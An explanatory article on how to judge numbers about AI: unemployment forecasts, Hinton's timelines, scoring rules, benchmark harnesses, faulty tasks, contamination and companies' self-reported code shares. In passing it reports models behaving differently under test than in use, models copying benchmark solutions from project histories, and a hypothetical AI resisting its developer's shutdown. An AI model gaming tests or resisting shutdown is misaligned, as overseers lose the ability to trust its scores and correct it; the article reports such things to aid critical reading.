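# How to judge numbers about AI capabilities and risks from companies and advocates

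## What a number about AI can claim

Claims about artificial intelligence (AI) often include a number, such as the share of test questions a system answers correctly, the share of a company's code that software now writes, the year machines will match people, or the probability that they will kill everyone. Newspapers print these numbers side by side, although some are based on counts and others are only estimates of how strongly somebody expects an event. Readers who want to know whether a number is wrong have to check the two kinds differently.

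Most of these numbers come from five kinds of sources. AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build AI systems and publish figures about them. Risk advocates argue that AI could do grave harm and that governments should restrain it. Sceptics think that the companies, the advocates or both overstate what the systems can do. Independent evaluators, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, test systems that others built. Forecasting bodies, such as the Forecasting Research Institute, collect predictions and later compare them with events. All of them have a stake in being believed, but a number needs the same parts whoever states it.

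### Four kinds of number

A measurement of an existing system describes what somebody observed when the system did a task. For example, AI agents are systems that work through a task in many steps on their own. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written for governments, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour as of February 2026, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Somebody could show that this is wrong by running the same agents on the same tasks and seeing them fail, or by timing the programmers again and getting a different figure. Even an accurate test result can be a poor guide to what happens in real use, because the report warns that models now more often distinguish between the two.

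A self-reported figure is an organisation's measurement of itself that nobody outside has checked. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, the company's AI model, with workers in less exposed jobs. He found that unemployment had not worsened in the exposed group relative to the other, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. Any economist can redo the part of the comparison that uses public statistics, but the sorting of jobs by exposure relies on Anthropic's records of how customers use Claude. An error in that sorting would come to light only if the company found it or let an outsider look.

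A projection takes measurements from several dates and extends them by a rule. The programming tasks above grew at least threefold in length in a year, so a projection that assumes another threefold year would have them reach an hour and a half in early 2027. The measurements may be faulty, or the growth may not continue, and we can find out about the growth only when the date arrives. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress through 2030 slows or stops, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically. This range fairly reflects how little anybody knows, but it covers nearly every outcome, so hardly any outcome could count against it, whereas a prediction of any one of these paths could turn out wrong.

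A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person expects an event. When the event is human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, people in the field call this probability p(doom). A single outcome can refute a probability of 0 or 1, but not one of 0.2, because a forecaster who says 0.2 has allowed for both outcomes. Forecasters can still be judged on their record over many questions, but only if they commit to a number each time. Fortune reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, once put the probability of an AI takeover at "more than 1%" and "less than 99%". He added that pretty much all the experts could agree on that range. It is easy to agree on because it excludes only near-certainty in either direction.

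### The parts of a checkable claim

The American unemployment rate is a good model because people have argued over its definition for decades. It was 4% in November 2026. The quantity is the number of people without a job who are available for work and actively looking for it, about 6.9 million. The denominator is the civilian labour force of 170.5 million, which includes those 6.9 million and everyone with a job. The date is November 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics measured it. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* gives all these figures.

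A number also depends on how it was measured. An unemployment rate depends on a survey of households and its rules about who counts as looking for work. An AI system's score depends partly on the harness, the software around the model during a test, which determines the model's tools and memory, how many retries it gets and how long it may run. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses.

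A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether it came true. If the forecast is about a figure that may be revised, the criterion must specify which edition counts. The Bureau at one point put the September 2026 gain in American jobs at 60,000 and later cut the figure to 3,000. A forecast of "more than 50,000 new jobs in September" would have come true on the earlier figure and failed on the later one.

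### Amodei on unemployment

On 28 May 2025 the news site Axios published an interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) says AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. Those are the reporters' words. The statement gives a quantity, a range and a time frame, which is more than most warnings offer. In today's labour force, that range is 17 to 34 million unemployed people.

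The forecast gives no probability. "Could" is compatible with a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and the sentence will still be true if American unemployment never passes 6% before June 2030. The forecast also leaves unclear whether the percentage is of all people or only of the labour force. In the one passage where Axios quotes Amodei himself on the number, he imagines a world with cancer cured and the economy growing at 10% a year in which "20% of people don't have jobs". The official unemployment rate counts only people in the labour force, which included 61.8% of American adults in November 2026. About 41% of adults had no job that month, most of them retired, studying, ill or caring for somebody. Read literally, Amodei's 20% would be about half that share. He surely meant something closer to the official rate, but a forecast should make that clear.

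Even the official unemployment rate is disputable, because it excludes people who have given up looking for work. In November 2026 the rate fell slightly while the labour force shrank by 178,000, and 5.5 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job. Counting them as unemployed raises the rate from 4% to about 7%. If AI discouraged people from looking for work, the official rate could stay below Amodei's forecast even if he were right about the damage.

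A banking crisis or a pandemic could push unemployment past 10% without AI, and the Axios sentence includes no test for whether AI caused the rise.

The headline unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026 and 4% in November, eighteen months after the interview, which is nowhere near the level Amodei warned of. That is some evidence against a rise early in his window but very little against a later one, since the window runs to May 2030. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year, at least not because of AI. Lichtenberg contrasts this with Amodei's warning. The two differ in tone, but both could be right, because McCrory's year ends almost three years before Amodei's five. McCrory also never says how large a rise he would notice, and he grants that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has softened. Amodei spoke in May 2026 of automation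 multiplying what workers produce, and a month later said that lasting job loss may be intrinsic to the technology. Without a fixed criterion, nobody can tell whether he withdrew, kept or replaced his original forecast.

A version that could be scored needs two sentences:

> With probability p, the US unemployment rate, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics first publishes it, will reach 10% in at least one month from June 2026 to May 2030. If it does, then with probability q, unemployment will have risen since May 2025 by at least five percentage points more in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, according to a list published beforehand.

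The second sentence is an imperfect substitute for "because of AI", since a recession could happen to hit the exposed occupations hardest. The five-point threshold is arbitrary, but any threshold would do if somebody set it in advance. Amodei would have to supply p and q, and a separate p for 20% would show which end of his range he takes seriously.

### Hinton on the time left

Hinton's statement is harder to repair. On 16 September 2026 he spoke alongside Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra at a private briefing on AI risk called by Senator Bernie Sanders, which The Next Web had announced in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, which takes the quote from NBC News. Accounts differ on where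 he said this. NDTV Profit reports that it was during the briefing, while Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article for the Greek edition of HuffPost, reports that it was as he left.

News reports differ on what Geoffrey Hinton's "year" refers to. NDTV Profit describes it as the time Congress has to put safeguards in place. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* describes it as the time humans have "to control AI". *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, puts the year directly after his remark that many researchers now expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years. A reader of that report would conclude that Hinton expects superintelligence by September 2027.

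Hinton probably does not expect superintelligence within a year. In November 2026, he said he had been telling people that machines might become smarter than us within ten years, and that he found a colleague's figure of 18 months terrifying, according to Știrile ProTV's Romanian report *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*. The 18-month figure would be unlikely to frighten him if he already expected superintelligence in a year. The reading that he meant the time left to act fits best. He was more definite in May 2023, when he said in remarks broadcast by KUNC (2023) that something with greater general intelligence than a person might be "maybe only five years away". That prediction gives an event and a rough date of 2028, but no test for recognising the event.

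The September statement includes a length of time and a starting date, but no probability, no event that would end the period, and nobody to judge whether that event has happened. A deadline for action also compares what would happen if Congress acted in time with what would happen if it acted too late, and only one of these will occur. If nothing terrible has happened by September 2028, Hinton can still say that the chance to prevent a disaster has passed.

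Conditional forecasts can get at least part of this into a form that somebody could score. Let "action" mean that the AI Kill Switch Act is in force. Two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have proposed this bill, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. Let "loss of control" mean that by the end of 2030 an AI system has kept running for 30 days against its developer's efforts to stop it, and that a government evaluator has confirmed this. Hinton would then give a probability of loss of control for each of these cases:

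> (a) The Act is in force by 16 September 2027.
>
> (b) The Act comes into force in the year after that.
>
> (c) The Act is not in force by 16 September 2028.

If the probabilities are 10% for (a), 40% for (b) and 45% for (c), numbers invented here for illustration, the claim "a year, but not much more" has a definite meaning, which is that action within the year helps a great deal and the same action a year later hardly helps. If they are 40%, 41% and 45%, Hinton would still be worried but would have no grounds for naming a year. Only one of the cases will happen, so only one of the probabilities can be scored.

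Hinton's "maybe a year" can stand as an appeal to act without the missing parts, because a warning can be worth heeding even at a low probability. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking "before it's too late" doesn't need to give a date. But Hinton's remark to reporters spread worldwide because it sounded like a date, and it is little evidence about timing beyond the fact that he is alarmed.

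Adding dates alone does not fix a vague claim. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who founded the AI safety group Alignment Research Center, spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). By November he was giving time periods, with a high risk of AI taking control within three years and a significant risk within six to twelve months. The 18-month figure that frightened Hinton came from Christiano. Readers still can't tell whether "high" means 20% or 80%.

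### Averages, calibration and scores

The median and mean of a set of forecasts can differ widely. Suppose five forecasters put the probability of 10% unemployment by May 2030 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%. The median, the middle answer in order of size, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 16%, mostly because one forecaster answered 60%. Reporting either is honest, but a headline writer can pick whichever suits the story, so a reader should ask which one it is. For dates, the median is often the only option, because a mean can't include an answer of "never". If the answers are 2028, 2032, 2040, 2060 and "never", the median is 2040.

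Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of a hundred events to which a calibrated forecaster gave a 20% chance, about twenty should occur. Calibration can't be judged from a single statement like Amodei's or Hinton's, whatever happens, because establishing it takes many forecasts. A calibrated forecast can also be unhelpful. A forecaster who gives every day of the year the yearly average chance of rain is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

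Scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score for one forecast is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The table below scores three invented forecasts against the real American figures for November 2026.

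| Forecast for November 2026 | p | What happened | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment below 5% | 0.9 | Yes (4%) | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| More jobs on payrolls than in October | 0.7 | No (6,000 fewer) | 0.49 | 1.204 |
| Unemployment above October's 4.1% | 0.2 | No (4%) | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | 0.511 |

Somebody who answered 0.5 every time would average 0.25 and 0.693, so this forecaster did better than that despite the miss on payrolls. Somebody who leaned the same way but answered 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 would average 0.327 and 1.542. That one confident mistake would make both scores worse than those from answering 0.5 every time.

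A forecaster can't improve her expected Brier or logarithmic score by exaggerating. Suppose she believes an event has probability q but announces p. Her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and lower is better. Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so she does best by announcing q. The same argument works for the logarithmic score.

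The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ sharply when an event happens that a forecaster thought nearly impossible. Hinton told a New York audience that when the Nobel committee called, he put the odds of someone like him winning the physics prize at "maybe one in two million" (Fortune, 2026). Treated as a forecast, that gets a Brier score of almost exactly 1, the worst possible, and a forecast of one in a hundred would score only slightly better, at 0.98. The logarithmic scores are 14.5 and 4.6, and a forecast of zero would get an infinite logarithmic penalty. While a rare event has not happened, though, forecasters' scores barely differ under either rule. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by about 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.009 on the logarithmic one.

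## Benchmark scores

When a company releases a model, most of the measurements it publishes are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to public software projects. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the fault. A program then runs tests that the model can't see, and the task counts as solved only if the code passes all of them (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

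A benchmark score depends on the choice of tasks, harness, number of attempts and grading rule. Changing any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same.

### The harness

In September 2026, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, got two scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense conversations that grow too long.

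The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through before it acts. ARC Prize's full results separate the two influences:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scores 36 points higher in OpenAI's harness than in the common one. Even with no reasoning effort, it scores higher in OpenAI's harness than it does at maximum effort in the common one.

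OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

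OpenAI argues that its settings match the ones its customers use, and the higher figure would tell a customer more. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it wants to compare companies' models under the same conditions. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. But comparing one model's score in one harness with another model's score in the other is misleading. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, and only a footnote mentions that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness. Sol ran in the Standard one. The comparison spread widely, and the news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it printed it too. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

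### Attempts and grading

SRE-Bench asks models to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would solve about 96% within four (1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴). Its actual score is far lower because it keeps failing on the same tasks, so a reader can't calculate a four-attempt score from a one-attempt score. The four-attempt score is more relevant to a hacker who can see whether a break-in worked and try again, and the one-attempt score is more relevant to a person sending a payment, who may get only one chance.

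Grading can make an even larger difference. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduced a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from a pile of receipts and emails while new messages arrive. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Each has about 27 checkpoints on average, and a grading program compares the final state of the computer with them. *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the same benchmark, writes out the two ways of turning these results into a percentage. If task i gets a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks:

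> Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
>
> Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that did nine tenths of every task but finished none would get 90% on the partial score and 0% on full completion. Claude Opus 4.8, the best system in the original tests, got 54.8% on the partial score and 20.6% on full completion.

OpenAI's launch table lists a score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so the comparable figure is the partial score of 54.8%. Comparing it with the full-completion rate of 20.6% would wrongly suggest that performance on computer use had more than tripled. Even the comparison with 54.8% is inexact, because OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, which number 82 of the 108 according to *RSIAgent*. The launch table doesn't give Astra's full-completion rate, which could be anything up to 72.6%.

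The benchmark includes partial credit because full completion gives the same zero to an agent that did nothing and to one that missed only a final check. The partial score is therefore better for tracking progress. Full completion, the benchmark's main measure, is more relevant to somebody who wants to hand over an expense claim and forget about it.

### Faulty tasks

Benchmark tasks can also contain errors, as three audits of well-known benchmarks found in 2026. The audits' percentages are easy to misread because they are calculated from different totals.

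| Benchmark | What reviewers looked at | Faulty tasks | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks | 82 (59.4% of the 138) | at least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 731 tasks by automated filter, then the 286 it flagged | 200 or 249, depending on the review | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 problems | 147 | 42% |

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, but it audited only tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Faults are most likely to turn up in those tasks, so the figure does not mean that most of the benchmark was broken. At least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that were missing from the description. In one, a repair could pass only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name the model would have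 had to guess. Another 18.8% had tests for features that weren't in the description.

If nobody could honestly solve the 82 faulty tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Progress had slowed in the six months before the audit, when the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The faulty tasks may explain some of that slowdown.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, while engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a programmer who audited the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates don't conflict,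 because models can still pass some broken tasks. Some tests are so lax that an incomplete repair passes, which inflates scores. The best models had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which they could not have done if 30% of its tasks were unsolvable.

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Mathematicians wrote and vetted them, but an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, as Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, announced in May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part. Scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news aggregator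 Backlist. The faulty problems had apparently distorted scores much more than rankings, so a FrontierMath score from before June 2026 shouldn't go on the same chart as a later one.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or answers appeared in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public websites. To test SWE-bench Verified for contamination, OpenAI had one model question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini could reproduce a task's wording and fix from its ID number alone.

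This proves exposure but doesn't show how many points it added to the score. Better evidence of an effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a setting from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that setting, but the task description didn't mention it.

Models can also find answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after discovering that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The harness should have hidden those records.

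Testing models on fresh tasks is the best check on a benchmark score. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on one built from weaknesses of the previous three months, while Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may explain some of the drop, but the new tasks may also be harder, and outsiders can't easily find out because OpenAI built them itself. The lower figures are the better starting point for estimating how either model would do on a newly discovered weakness.

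### Choosing which scores to publish

A company can run many tests and publish the best results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then infers each AI model's strength from which models it beat and how strong they were.

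Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes on which of two answers is better. "The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, combined records of about two million of these votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions in the Arena shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. The researchers then tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

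The advantage comes from picking the highest of several uncertain scores, which will be too high on average even if all the versions are equally good. The identical copies had 95% margins of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. With normally distributed errors of that size, the best score among 27 identical versions would be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, and Singh and colleagues couldn't see their private scores, so outsiders don't know how much Meta gained.

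Big companies also received more data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the total. The researchers also trained models with and without Arena data and tested them on requests similar to the Arena's. The win rate was 23.5% without Arena data and 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mixture. Adding Arena data helped little on other tasks.

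The operators reject these conclusions. According to The Decoder, they consider it legitimate to use early testing to find out which version people like best. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promises a policy that explicitly allows all companies to test several versions, and argues that the bias from picking a winner disappears quickly because new votes keep arriving. New votes should pull a lucky score back down, but they don't cancel the benefit of training on Arena data, and they come too late for the headlines on launch day. Most of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes in the Arena and had complained that the site rarely showed its model. That is a reason to check their interpretation, but it doesn't change the fact that the two identical copies got different scores.

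OpenAI's table for Astra uses a milder kind of selection, reporting each score as the maximum over all effort settings. The table includes comparisons that Astra lost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, it lists 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But many other cells for competitors are empty, so readers can't tell whether those competitors would have won.

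### How much could be chance

Even without selection, a score from a few runs is uncertain. The AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over a simulated company network in a 32-step attack. One version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version in 6 of 10. Ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the success rate doubled.

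The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates for an observed proportion. For k successes in n runs, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

> [ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is about 11–60% for 3 successes in 10 runs and about 31–83% for 6 in 10, so the two overlap heavily. If the nine successes and eleven failures were dealt out at random to the two versions, ten runs each, the versions would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The later version may well be better, but these twenty runs are weak evidence for it. With 30 and 60 successes in 100 runs each, the intervals would be about 22–40% and 50–69%, and the improvement would be hard to doubt.

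The interval covers only random variation between runs on this one network. The rate could be different on another network, and more runs on this one would not show whether it is.

Benchmarks with more tasks give narrower ranges, though these are often still wider than people expect. If we treat OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks as a random sample of such work, a score of 20.6% has an interval of about 14–29%. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, and Claude Fable 5.1's 87.8% corresponds to 36, so Astra's ten-point lead is a difference of four problems.

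Most benchmark papers don't provide uncertainty ranges for their results. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covered leading academic conferences, so it may have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

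### Does the test measure what its name promises?

A benchmark can have sound tasks and precise scores but still be a poor measure of "reasoning" or "safety". Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers they reviewed defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

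In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the ability or safety property each is supposed to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If the names are accurate, two reasoning tests should produce similar rankings, and a reasoning test should agree less with a knowledge test.

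Ability benchmarks often agreed as strongly across groups as within them. A model that did well on knowledge tests tended to do well on reasoning tests too, so the separate labels added little. This could mean that the tests are bad at separating the abilities, or that strong models are better at nearly everything, and we can't tell which from rankings alone. But safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly, so a model could look safe on one and not on another with a similar name.

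The BBQ benchmark seems to be mislabeled. It uses questions designed to elicit social stereotypes, and companies often report its accuracy score as their only measure of bias. In the rankings of Desai and colleagues, that score correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. A company could therefore improve its "bias" result by making its model better at reasoning. A weak correlation between bias tests doesn't prove that one of them is bad, because the researchers group tests broadly and two bias tests may measure different kinds of bias. Given such a correlation, though, a claim that a model is "less biased" should name the test.

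### Comparisons with people

The best-known comparison between a model and people dates from March 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. News reports then made a mistake that is still common. They claimed that GPT-4 was better than 90% of lawyers, although many people who take the exam never become lawyers.

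In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the percentile to results from Illinois's February exam. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score lower than the usual candidates. GPT-4's score of 298 was below the 69th percentile of a July group, at about the 62nd of first-time candidates, and at about the 48th of those who passed. On the essays alone, where GPT-4 was weakest, it was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

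GPT-4's answers were the same in all these comparisons. Martínez also questioned the essay marks because the graders hadn't used the official procedure. None of this is evidence about current models, which are far stronger than GPT-4. But a percentile always depends on the comparison group, and comparing a model with the lowest-scoring group gives the most impressive figure.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because a typical person may not solve every game that people can solve, and the score also takes off points for wasted moves. ARC Prize judges efficiency against the median number of moves among testers who completed a level, which excludes those who gave up. Astra needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels, but it did so in the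 Provider Adapter harness.

### The case for benchmarks

The main argument for benchmarks is that the alternatives are worse. A demonstration shows one hand-picked example, and a user's impression depends on what that user asked. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, and running them all in the same harness prevents a company from setting up the test to suit its own product. Using the same tasks also makes some faults less harmful, because a broken task that no model can solve lowers every score equally. It doesn't fix contamination, which affects some models more than others.

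Outsiders can rerun a benchmark, which they can't do with a company's private impressions. Epoch AI publishes its prompt, its code and its limits, including a limit of a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) for each problem. With an outside run, readers don't have to trust the company's arithmetic or its choice of which runs to report. A rerun doesn't fix flawed tasks, but the audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath were possible only because the tasks stayed the same long enough for someone to examine them.

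Combined indices, which average many benchmarks, reduce the effects of chance and selection. If the errors of k equally precise tests are independent, the error of their average shrinks by a factor of √k, and a company can't win by advertising only its best result. OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model, but OpenAI's own table includes an Artificial Analysis index on which three Claude models beat it. Astra scored 61.2, and the highest-scoring Claude model, Fable 5.1, scored 65.7. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the tests share, such as those from training on public answers, and someone still has to choose the tests and their weights. The work of Desai and colleagues suggests that an index is better justified as a rough measure of general strength than a single benchmark is as a measure of "reasoning".

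The best way to check whether high scores carry over to real work is to use harder tests of the same activity. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the original OSWorld benchmark, whose typical task takes a person about two minutes. It completed about one in five of the much longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*.

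## Companies' figures about their own work

Outsiders can't recount the code inside Google or Anthropic the way they can rerun a benchmark. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, public knowledge about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures from companies.

Three percentages from 2026 are especially well known. Google reports that AI writes 75% of its new code. Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges into its shared codebase and "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. All three are self-reported, and none measures how much faster the companies work.

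### Google's 75%

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the figure in April in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), a post for the conference where Google presents its cloud products to business customers. He describes the code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers" and says the share was 50% the previous autumn. It was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

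Pichai gives a share of "all new code" but doesn't say what unit Google counts. Suppose an engineer accepts 60 lines from a model, rewrites 20 of them and types another 40 herself. The AI share is 60% if Google counts the lines she accepted and 40% if it counts only the lines she left alone. If Google counts every change in which AI took part, the share is 100%. Pichai also doesn't say whether Google counted the same way in 2024, when the tools did much less on their own, so part of the rise could come from a change in counting.

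Google did the counting itself. "Approved by engineers" means a person accepted the code, but readers can't tell from the phrase how closely that person read it or how long the checking took.

The post's one figure about programming speed is that agents and engineers finished a "particularly complex" code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Unless Google did the same migration twice, the slower time is an estimate. The migration is also a single example, chosen for a sales event. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls such claims about time "pretty impossible to fact-check".

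### Anthropic's 80%

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more precise figure: in May 2026, the company could attribute over 80% of the lines merged to production to Claude. Anthropic's own tracking system makes the attribution and misses some of Claude's lines. The remaining lines also include code that ordinary software generated automatically. Both make Claude's share lower than it would be in a comparison of only the lines Claude wrote and the lines people typed.

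Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In January a spokesperson gave a company-wide range of 70–90%. Boris Cherny, who leads the company's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote 100% of his own code, as Fortune (2026) reported. These figures can all be right because they cover different code, but the highest ones need checking. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of 90%, which had seemed to fulfil a forecast by Amodei.

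Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the article's introduction gives the comparison period as 2021–2025. If the 2024 output is one unit, Claude's share of "over 80%" is at least 6.4 of the current eight units. At most one of those can have replaced code that people used to write, so most of Claude's code is additional, and the percentage doesn't mean that engineers handed over 80% of their old work. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

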